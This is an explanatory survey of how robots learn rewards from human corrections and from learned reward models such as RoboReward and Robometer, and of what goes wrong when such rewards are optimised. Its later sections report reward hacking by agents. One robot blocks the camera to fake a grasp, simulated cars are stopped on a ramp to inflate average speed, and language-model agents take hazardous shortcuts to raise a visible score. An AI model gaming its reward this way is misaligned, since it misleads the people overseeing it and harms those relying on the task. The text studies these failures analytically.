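In the first of two user studies by Losey and colleagues, ten people physically corrected a seven-jointed robot arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high or over a laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing than when it used impedance control without learning. Their rating of how well it understood them rose from 1.70 to 5.10 on a seven-point scale. They didn't find it any more predictable, and one participant thought that a hard enough push sometimes switched it into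 another mode. The robot had only one weight to learn in each task, and the researchers had shown participants the trajectory to aim for.

The second study, with twelve people, compared the two update rules. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced weights significantly closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, the robot using this rule was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but ended up with a worse height. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. The choice of rule made no significant difference to how long or how hard they pushed.

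### One formula for many signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a push, a demonstration and many other signals fit one model. The person picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal C$, and a *grounding* $\psi$ translates each option into robot trajectories so that the robot can calculate what it would be worth to her:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

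Inverse reward design is the case where the options are written rewards. Others need only a new option set and a new grounding.

| Signal | What she could have done | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either trajectory | The one she picked is probably better |
| Demonstration | Show any trajectory | Hers is close to the best |
| Push on the arm | Push it any other way | The bent trajectory beats those that other pushes would give |
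| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stopping there is better than carrying on |
| Written reward | Write any other reward | The behaviour it produces in the training environment is good |
| Spoken instruction | Give any other instruction | Trajectories that fit her words are good on average |
| Praise or punishment | Give the other | Praise means the robot did better than she expected, and punishment means it did worse |
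| State of a room | Leave it in any other state | The past behaviour that leads to this state is good |

What a robot can infer from an instruction depends heavily on the option set, which contains everything the person could have said. If someone says "Do not go into the water", a robot that stands still has obeyed her. But she could have told it to stay where it was, and the fact that she didn't suggests that she wants it to go somewhere.

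If the signals are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply their likelihoods. It can also calculate which kind of signal to ask for next. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative early on, and comparisons were better later for refining the reward. They also propose treating a person's choice of signal as evidence. If someone switches the robot off when they could have nudged it, a small correction was probably not enough.

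The weak point is that the robot usually has to assume the option set. Suppose someone demonstrates a task by guiding a heavy arm along a low path because she can't lift it any higher. A robot that thinks she could have chosen any height will conclude that she likes it low. Jeon and colleagues warn that, with a wrong model of the person, a robot can infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. (Systematic biases in how people choose cause similar errors.)

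### What an unbroken vase reveals

The method in the last row of the table lets a robot learn before anyone has given it feedback. In an example from Shah and Krasheninnikov, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. The robot can predict that it would break the vase, but it hasn't been told that this would be bad. However, Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now.

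Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 2% chance of breaking it on any given day, while someone who does care never breaks it. After 100 days, a careless owner's vase would still be intact 13% of the time. A robot that started out undecided and found the vase intact would be 88% sure that Alice cares. If the vase stands in a corner where the daily chance is only 0.1%, the robot would be only 52% sure. Shah and Krasheninnikov found the same limitation in one of their test environments, where the vase was far from Alice's usual routes.

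Their algorithm considers everything Alice might have done over a fixed period before the robot arrived. For each candidate reward, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the state the robot sees, and it searches for the reward that maximizes this total. States that take effort to produce are the most informative. Apples in a basket suggest that Alice wants apples picked, but dust on a vase is weak evidence of what she wants because it would settle there under almost any reward.

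The robot then has to combine this inferred reward with the one Alice gave it, and the two can conflict. In a messy room, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to tidy up, even if she has just asked it to. Shah and Krasheninnikov add the two rewards with an adjustable weight, though they think the robot should ideally ask her. They tested the method only on small grids where the robot knew the effect of every action and had good features, including one for the vase.

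### When the robot lacks the feature

All these methods explain behaviour in terms of features the robot already has. Suppose the person pushes the arm sideways to keep the coffee away from her laptop, but the robot measures only the cup's height and angle. The push also lowers the cup slightly, so the robot infers that she wants it lower and will carry it over the laptop again, at a lower height.

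In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimate how confident the robot can be that its current model accounts for a correction, as Wang (2026) explains in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. If no candidate reward makes the correction look sensible, the robot should learn less from it.

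A small calculation shows why this helps. The robot assigns equal probability to the person caring about the cup's height and caring about its angle. She pushes the arm sideways, though she could also have pushed it down to fix the height, straightened the cup to fix the angle, or pushed the arm up. Fixing what she cares about is worth 2 points to her. The other corrections are worth nothing, except that the sideways push is worth half a point if she cares about height.

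| What the robot assumes about her | Belief that she cares about height |
|---|---|
| She chooses fairly reliably ($\beta = 2$) | 73% |
| Equally likely to be fairly reliable or, as far as its features can tell, random ($\beta = 0$) | 53% |

The sideways push is a poor choice under both rewards. With $\beta = 2$, it has a probability of 4.6% if she cares about height and 1.7% if she cares about the angle, compared with 25% if her choice is unrelated to either. The robot in the second row therefore assigns a probability of 89% to its features not explaining her push, and its belief about the height hardly changes.

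This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it doesn't teach the robot what she wants. She has to keep pushing, much as she would with impedance control, until the robot has a feature for the laptop. The robot could ask her for a new feature when its confidence is low, but a clumsy push can also lower its confidence. Repeated pushes in the same direction at the same place would be better evidence that a feature is missing. The targeted questions of Merker and colleagues don't solve this problem, because they need a list of candidate features that already includes the neglected one.

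### When people intervene

A robot can learn from when a person corrects it as well as how, but the timing can mislead. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a vehicle that drifts off its path until the supervisor takes over just before it would hit a tree. A robot that copies the supervisor learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the path. Supervisors may intervene late because they are distracted or waiting to see if the robot recovers by itself.

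Zhu and colleagues assume that a supervisor intervenes when the errors over a recent stretch of behaviour add up to more than a threshold, which is higher when she is less attentive. Suppose she steps in when her threshold is 5 and lets another stretch pass when it is 2. The errors in the first stretch total more than 5 and those in the second no more than 2, so the first is worse. If the thresholds were swapped, the two stretches couldn't be ranked. Their method collects the pairs it can rank and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn a cost for each action. It then trains the robot to copy the supervisor where she took over and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere, including those it took as it drifted off course before she intervened.

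In simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid, this reduced crashes without sacrificing performance. It requires supervisors to estimate afterwards how late they were, but the estimates need not be very precise.

Wang instead looks for preferences in the behaviour that led up to each correction, using 876 corrections from 120 people. One hypothesis is that the person finds the robot's behaviour steadily worse until she intervenes, so each moment is better than the next. Another is that the behaviour improves to a peak and then gets worse, in which case the program also has to estimate when the peak came. After the intervention, the corrected trajectory counts as better than the rest of the robot's plan, but not necessarily the best possible.

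No one can directly observe how much people valued each moment, so Wang tested the learned values on two other tasks. Preferences from after the intervention were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, while those from before it were good for predicting when the person would make a correction. Combining the two kinds of preferences worked well on both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

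## Reward models for robots that do many tasks

The methods so far mostly learn one reward for one task. A robot meant to fold laundry and make coffee would need a new round of questions or corrections for each task. Many such robots now run on a *vision-language-action policy*, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" into movements.

Developers train these policies mainly by imitation, often on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Imitation needs no reward, but small errors build up over a long task, and the robot can at best do as well as the people it copies. To do better, it has to practise, which requires some measure of how well each attempt went.

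### Practising with success labels

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a very simple measure. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how the company trains a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and then improves it on a particular task by repeating three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
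2. The program trains a *value function*, a second network that looks at the camera images and the instruction and predicts how the attempt will turn out.
3. The program uses these predictions to mark each action as good or bad, then retrains the policy on everything collected so far, including the marks.

The reward behind the value function is the same for every task:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

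$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant, so a failed attempt always scores badly. For a successful attempt, the total is minus the number of steps it took. The value function therefore effectively predicts the time remaining.

Suppose the model predicts that the robot needs 1,000 more steps to finish making an espresso, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The prediction fell by 100 in 50 steps, so those actions were 50 steps better than expected. If the robot had dropped the filter holder and the prediction had risen to 1,300, its actions would have been 350 steps worse than expected. During training, the policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" with actions that score above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" with the rest. During deployment, it always receives "Advantage: positive", which lets it use what it learned from bad attempts without imitating them.

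Expert corrections always count as positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

On physical robots, the method more than doubled successful completions per hour on the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These are good results for a reward that contains almost no information about the task beyond what people provide when they label the attempts. Much of the recent work on robot rewards tries to automate that labeling.

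### Asking a language model

An early approach, used in Eureka (2023), was to have a language model write the reward as code. To teach a robot to open a microwave, the code might reward it for moving its hand closer to the handle and for each degree the door opens. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robometer* that most such methods need exact information about the state of the world. A simulator can provide the door's angle, but a robot in a real kitchen usually has only camera images.

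Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, can evaluate images of a robot's attempts at a task directly. RL-VLM-F (2024) used one in place of a human annotator to compare such images, then trained a reward model for that task on the comparisons.

Newer methods skip the task-specific training. One shows GPT-5 mini the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks how far along the task is in each. Another asks a model whether the robot completed the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Liang and colleagues tested how well each method ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relation to the right order. The two methods scored 0.19 and 0.13. A vision-language model without special training is apparently much better at recognising what is in a robot video than at judging whether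 the robot completed the task.

### A score from one to five

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) train vision-language models specifically for this judgment. The models take an instruction and a video of a whole attempt, and return a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The researchers chose this scale after an experiment in simulation. Robots learned almost as well from a model's progress scores as from the simulator's record of success, but noticeably worse from a model's yes-or-no judgments.

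The main obstacle was that public robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which give a model few examples of what should score low. Lee and colleagues therefore created examples of failure from the successful videos. For some, they kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a complete failure to "clean the pot on the stove" and partial progress towards putting the pepper on a shelf. They cut other videos short. They also included RoboArena, a collection of real successes and failures that human evaluators had scored. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller of their two models was off by an average of 1.45 points instead of 0.85.

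They then tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that did not appear in the training data. A person had checked the reference score for every attempt. The larger RoboReward model came first, with an average error of 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini followed with 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robot data to estimate progress, came eleventh with 0.91. For comparison, a model that always answered 3 would be off by an average of 1.2 points if all five scores were equally common. The ranking dates from January 2026, so it doesn't cover newer general models.

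It may also overstate how well GPT-5 mini performs, because that model helped to design the altered instructions and checked the scores before people did. On RoboArena, where the original scores came from people, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse (0.86) than the open model that Lee and colleagues used as the starting point for their training (0.85).

The averages combine very different results for different robots and scenes. The best model's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot handling towels. It had trained on 2,384 examples from the first set and only 161 from the second. Scarce data can't fully explain the gap, because the error was 0.49 on another set with 97 training examples.

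The researchers tested whether the scores were good enough to learn from by using them to train a physical WidowX arm on two tasks. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

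With 20 trials, the gap between 80% and 90% is two attempts, so the drawer results don't show a clear difference between RoboReward and a person. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER is more convincing because it is large on both tasks.

Lee and colleagues looked at some of the Gemini model's mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slipped to one side and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging in the air above the towel. When they asked the model to describe the first video, it identified the objects correctly but described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. They suggest that the model relied on how such a task usually goes instead of following what happened.

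False successes do the most damage early in training, when real successes are rare. Suppose a reward model recognises every success but also rewards one failure in ten. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time would earn 5 rewards for successes and 9 or 10 for failures in 100 attempts, so about two thirds of its rewards would go to failures. Once it succeeds 75% of the time, the same error rate would reward only two or three failures in 100 attempts.

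### Learning from failed attempts

Liang and colleagues' Robometer model estimates progress at every moment of a video instead of giving one score at the end. For a successful demonstration, the training target is the fraction of the video that has passed, so the halfway frame counts as 50% progress. A failed attempt has no such obvious target. For example, the robot may carry a cup most of the way and then drop it.

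The researchers also train the model to pick the better of two attempts, so that they don't have to put a number on failures. This resembles learning from human comparisons, except that the program can generate the answers itself. A successful attempt ranks above a failed one, an attempt at the requested task ranks above an attempt at a different task, and a normal video ranks above one that the program has partly played backwards. The training set contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people.

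The test used 976 new recordings from three institutions. They covered six kinds of body, counting human hands as one, and three of these were not in the training data. The table shows what each part of the training contributed.

| Training | Progress rises through a successful video | Ranks failed, partial and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
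| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure barely changes, while the second doubles. A program that ignored the images and counted frames would score a perfect 1 on the first measure, because successful videos always progress from start to finish. The ranking is a better guide to whether a robot could learn from the model. Without ties, a score of 0.64 would mean the model ordered 82% of pairs correctly.

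The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50 on the same ranking test. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, so more of Robometer's lead seems to come from its larger data set than from its method. Robometer's accuracy also depends on the scene. Its ranking score was 0.44 on a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, but rose to 0.80 after further training on that collection.

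When a policy practised a single-stage task on a physical arm, Robometer's rewards raised its success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while RoboReward's raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer's rewards raised the rate from 20% to 70%, and RoboReward's produced no improvement. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the robot to repeat the mistake. The comparison somewhat favours Robometer, because Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score finished attempts, and here it also had to decide when an attempt was finished.

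Liang and colleagues also used the model to detect failures in 100 recordings of another robot. They measured its performance with an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Robometer averaged 0.81 over seven tasks, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward, but scored only 0.58 on folding a towel.

### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

A model that both scores attempts and compares them can give one attempt the higher score but rank the other as better. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, had GPT-5 mini label robot videos in both ways and found such reversals in 20% of the pairs. A network that learns from both kinds of label is therefore trained on conflicting labels for the same videos.

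In tests, the comparisons matched human judgment better than the scores did, so the method keeps the comparisons and adjusts the scores. Suppose four attempts, ordered from worst to best according to the comparisons, have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The second and third scores are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. The new scores, 1, 3, 3 and 5, no longer contradict any comparison. Apart from the rounding, the method makes the smallest changes that remove the contradictions.

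Wang and colleagues trained a model on the corrected scores, the comparisons and a set of questions about what the videos show. They included the questions because a model could learn to predict scores without understanding the scene. On their benchmark, the model scored 78.0% overall, about the same as GPT-5 mini (78.1%) and ten points above the smaller RoboReward model.

The correction removed every reversal from the training labels, but the trained model's scores agreed with its own comparisons only 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-5 mini and 57% for RoboReward. Scores can also be consistent with comparisons without being accurate. If GPT-5 mini ranks an attempt in which the drawer stayed shut as the better one, the program will adjust the scores to match.

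### Rewards from videos of people

People have recorded far more video of themselves doing housework than of robots doing it. The usual way to get a reward from such video is to score each frame by how close it is to the end. But people pause and get distracted. If someone opening a microwave stops for 100 frames to answer the telephone, every frame before the pause appears 100 frames further from success.

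Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, look at how objects move from one frame to the next. They track points on the relevant objects in first-person videos and train a network to predict where each point will go next. When the robot attempts the task, the program tracks the same kind of points and calculates

$$r_t = \sum_{p} \max\big(\cos\theta_{p,t},\ 0\big)$$

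where $\theta_{p,t}$ is the angle between the predicted and actual movement of point $p$ at time $t$. A point on the microwave door that moves exactly as predicted earns 1, one that is 60 degrees off earns 0.5, and one that moves sideways or backwards earns nothing. A telephone call now affects only the frames in which it happens. The program ignores the robot's arm, so the robot gets no credit for waving its gripper like a human hand while the door stays shut.

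The robot still needs ten demonstrations of its own to start. With these and about an hour of practice, the method could raise a physical robot's success rate on a task by over 30%. It matched or outperformed earlier methods across the simulated tasks and three tasks on the real robot.

Verghese and Atkeson describe the predicted movements as human preferences, but the network learns only what people usually do next with a microwave door, which may not be what a particular owner wants. The formula also depends only on the direction of movement, so a door that swings open gently earns the same reward at each step as one that flies open. Because moving backwards isn't penalized, the formula by itself would also reward a robot for opening and closing the door repeatedly. They suggest combining their reward with an assessment of the whole attempt from a model such as RoboReward.

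### Getting the job done and doing it well

Most of these models measure whether the robot has completed a task or is making progress, but people usually care about more than that. In Torne and colleagues' example of setting a table, the cutlery has to end up in the right place, but the robot should also be quick, avoid breaking the plates and not point a knife at anyone nearby.

RoboReward's scoring instructions consider only the final state and set no time limits. A garden robot told only to deliver tools could therefore earn 5 out of 5 even if it drove through the flower bed to do so. Robometer evaluates the whole video, but Liang and colleagues note that it can't sense contact forces or the firmness of a grip, and that they did not train it to recognise dangerous states. If a robot squeezes a glass too hard, the model gives no warning until the glass visibly breaks.

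Amin and colleagues' reward subtracts a point for every step, so the robot learns to work quickly. Any other requirement for how the robot does the task has to go into the definition of success. An espresso counts only if the robot makes it within 200 seconds without spilling the coffee or dropping the filter holder. In one laundry test, a folded T-shirt counts only if its collar faces up. This works for requirements that someone has thought of and that apply to all users, but it brings back part of the problem of writing a reward by hand. A person who would wait longer for a quieter robot can't express that preference by labeling attempts as successes or failures.

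In Torne and colleagues' method, people name their own criteria and compare the robot's attempts on each one, which comes closer to capturing how a person wants a job done. They can add criteria between rounds of training, starting with whether the robot gets through the first stages and moving to finer details as it improves. But somebody has to make these comparisons for each new task, and the general reward models were supposed to avoid that work.

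### What the probabilities are about

Russell's second principle requires a robot to be uncertain about what people want. Several of these systems instead estimate probabilities for how an attempt will turn out. Amin and colleagues' value function, for example, divides the possible outcomes into 201 ranges and gives a probability for each. If the robot's grip on a cup looks unsteady, the function might assign equal probabilities to a quick success and a failure, but the reward for each outcome remains fixed.

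Robometer similarly spreads its estimate over ten levels of progress and takes the average. An estimate of 50% could mean that the drawer is half open or that the camera can't see it clearly, but it doesn't reflect any uncertainty about whether the owner wanted the drawer open. The RoboReward models return a single score, and Verghese and Atkeson's network makes a single prediction for each point. None of these systems keeps several candidate objectives and weighs them against each other, so none can calculate when it would be worth asking the person what she meant.

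Zhou and Biyik keep a posterior over a network's weights, which shows that a neural reward model can represent this kind of uncertainty, but they learned a separate reward for each task. Extending their method to a general robot reward model would be difficult because it stores every direction in which the weights may vary, and each direction contains one number for every weight in the network. Robometer builds on a network with four billion weights, so storing 200 directions would take 800 billion numbers. Varying only a small part of the network would reduce the storage needed.

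The training data would also be a problem, because a posterior based on RoboReward's labels would describe what GPT-5 mini and a group of human evaluators count as a completed task. The robot would still need evidence from its owner to learn whether she cares about her flower bed.

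## Optimising a learned reward that is wrong

The accuracy figures for RoboReward and Robometer come from existing recordings. A robot that practises with such a reward model makes new attempts and gradually does more of whatever the model scores highly. If the model overrates a behaviour, the robot learns to do it more often, even if that behaviour was too rare in the recordings to affect the accuracy figure.

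### Right on 99% of attempts

Suppose a robot arm has to clear a table, and a reward model scores each attempt. If the robot acts at random, the score equals the true reward in 99% of attempts, and these rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 10. In the other 1%, the arm sweeps the dishes onto the floor. The model gives these attempts 12 points because the table ends up clear, but their true reward to the owner is −20.

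The robot simulates some number of random attempts and carries out the one with the highest score.

| Attempts to choose from | Chance of sweeping the dishes off | Average score from the model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 63% | 11.2 | −9.1 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 12.0 | −20.0 |

A little search helps, because the robot mostly finds better ways to clear the table, but with 100 attempts to choose from, it usually finds a sweep. The model's score keeps rising, so someone watching only that score would think the robot was steadily improving. The model's accuracy on random attempts is 99% in every row.

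Reinforcement learning can search harder than a method that picks from a fixed pool, because it changes the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more common. It can also reach behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data, where nobody has checked the reward model's scores.

### A grasp that only looked right

A reward model can also be wrong because it learned accurately from people who were mistaken. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, the robot put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. If people had made more comparisons from the same camera angle, they would have reinforced the mistake.

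The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which fixed this case. OpenAI doesn't report how often the trick occurred, and someone had to notice it before it could be fixed. Automated judges such as RoboReward and Robometer don't remove the risk, since they also rely on camera images.

### Causal confusion

A learned reward can be wrong even when people's answers are perfect. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a model relies on something that merely accompanies what people care about. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward, in which a robot had to reach a target with a two-jointed arm, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

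To get behaviour of varying quality, the researchers took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. A program then compared every pair among 324 trajectories by their true reward, which gave 52,326 error-free comparisons. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict reward from these comparisons, then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

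| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so the reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the failure.

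The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, high reward had a slight tendency to go with high speed, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. A formula from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps explain why a small weight can do so much damage:

$$\text{learned reward} = \alpha\, q + (1-\alpha)\, s$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the behaviour, $s$ is a feature that happened to earn reward in the training data, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9 and both $q$ and $s$ lie between 0 and 1 in the data. True quality then determines most comparisons. But if the robot can spin fast enough to raise $s$ to 50, it earns 5 points from speed, while perfect reaching earns only 0.9.

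In failed attempts, the feeding robot moved the spoon towards the mouth, then past it and behind the person's head. Most training trajectories approached from the front, where moving towards the head always brings the spoon closer to the mouth. The network had learned to reward a lower signed distance, which becomes negative behind the head, instead of a lower absolute distance.

The two errors respond to different remedies. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching but didn't help feeding, where the network had misused a feature that does matter, the distance to the mouth. More data raised the success rate in feeding from 5.7% with 780 answers to 60.3% with 52,326, but in reaching only from 4.0% to 10.0%. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the training data, but less closely in the situations that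 the trained policy visited.

Hiding information from the reward network did even more damage. In another version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network could observe the food and 4.0% when it could not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward network needed that information.

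These failures are not inevitable. For a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, the two larger data sets produced a reward roughly in line with the true one. Tien and colleagues worked mainly with fixed data sets, and asking new preference questions as the behaviour changes may catch some of these errors.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects this problem to *goal misgeneralisation*. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, and an agent can learn to run to the right instead of learning to collect the coin. The reward for the coin is correct throughout, so a perfect reward model would not have prevented this error.

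### What more capable agents find

A weak agent may never exploit the flaw in its reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as agents get better at optimising. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards by hand for simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and insulin dosing and for the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also varied training time and how precisely some agents could observe or act.

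In five of the nine cases, optimising the proxy led to low true reward. In four of those, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

One of the sudden drops happened in a task where self-driving cars join a motorway. People want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers slightly, while larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp.

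Stopping a car on the ramp can raise the proxy, which is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose twenty cars on the motorway slow down from 30 to 28 metres per second to let one car in, so all 21 travel at 28. If the car on the ramp stops instead, the others stay at 30 and the average over all 21 is 28.6, even though the passenger in the stopped car never arrives. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little reason to expect this behaviour.

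In this merging case, the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated, which might have served as a warning. But Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking where the correlation was clearly positive.

Four of the proxies did not cause such a drop. In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also tended to get higher game scores, though some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the medical risk but used more insulin, which is a worse result only for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment.

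The same mechanism appears in recent language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put models from 2025 into small text-based grid worlds with a reward visible to the agent and a hidden one that also counts safety. In a world with a hazardous shortcut, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened such gaps. The researchers usually didn't tell the models what the task was, which explains part of the problem, but one model still fell well short in a boat race after they told it to complete laps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces habits such as flattery and wordiness to reward models that compress many human aims into one score.

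### How good does a proxy have to be?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable by this definition.

| What the robot does with the tools | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Puts them in the shed | 10 | 10 |
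| Drops them outside the door | 9 | 1 |
| Leaves them where they are | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the options in the same order. But a robot that tosses a coin each day to choose between the shed and doing nothing averages 5 on both rewards. If it switches to always dropping the tools outside the door, its proxy reward rises to 9 and the true reward falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a robot can randomise freely, and neither reward is constant, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

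This is a demanding standard, because it counts bad switches that the robot may never make. Here, a robot that fully maximises the proxy puts the tools in the shed. If it also had to pick one of the three options without randomising, this proxy would be unhackable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examined proxies that leave out some of what a person values. In their model, the things she values compete for limited resources, and she would like more of each. Suppose a household robot has 60 minutes a day to divide among the floors, the dishes and the plants. Each job is worth the square root of the minutes spent on it, but the proxy ignores the plants.

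| Minutes on floors, dishes and plants | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 25, 25, 10 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 30, 30, 0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

At first the robot uses its idle time and the owner benefits. Once that time is used up, the robot can raise the proxy only by taking time from the plants. The loss in this example is modest because the plants' contribution can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which further optimisation drives the true reward down without limit. They also show that the person can get better results by updating the proxy over time. The argument depends on competition for resources, since a robot whose other work took nothing from the plants would have no reason to neglect them.

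In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) asked whether a small average error on the training data guarantees low regret. It does if the error is small enough, but how small it must be depends on the data. The average weights each kind of behaviour by how often it occurs. If a model overrates a behaviour by 100 points, but only one in 10,000 trajectories contains it, the mistake adds 0.01 to the average error. A policy that always behaves this way earns a reward that is wrong by 100 points. Fluri and colleagues proved that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret. Tien and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this.

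In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that has a fixed objective based only on outcomes and knows the world well enough to find the best policy for that objective. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer provides an impractically large amount of information about what she wants.

Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two cases. The first is what an agent could achieve with no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward. It would rearrange the world to suit that reward, and very few arrangements of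 the world are as good for people as the present one.

The amount of information matters because the objective must distinguish good outcomes from all the others the agent could cause. Human comparisons provide this information slowly. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, one ranking of the 324 trajectories determines the answers to all 52,326 pairwise comparisons, and that ranking contains at most about 2,240 bits, or 280 bytes.

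The theorem doesn't show how close any existing robot is to this danger. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Their setting excludes objectives that evaluate actions directly, as in imitation learning, and objectives that change as the person responds. Within this setting, they find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

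### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can also keep the agent's behaviour close to a policy that people already trust. Developers of language models often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model departs from an earlier version of itself. Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty for leaving the training data, but performance got even worse. They used a second network to measure the distance from the data, and the agent exploited that network's errors too.

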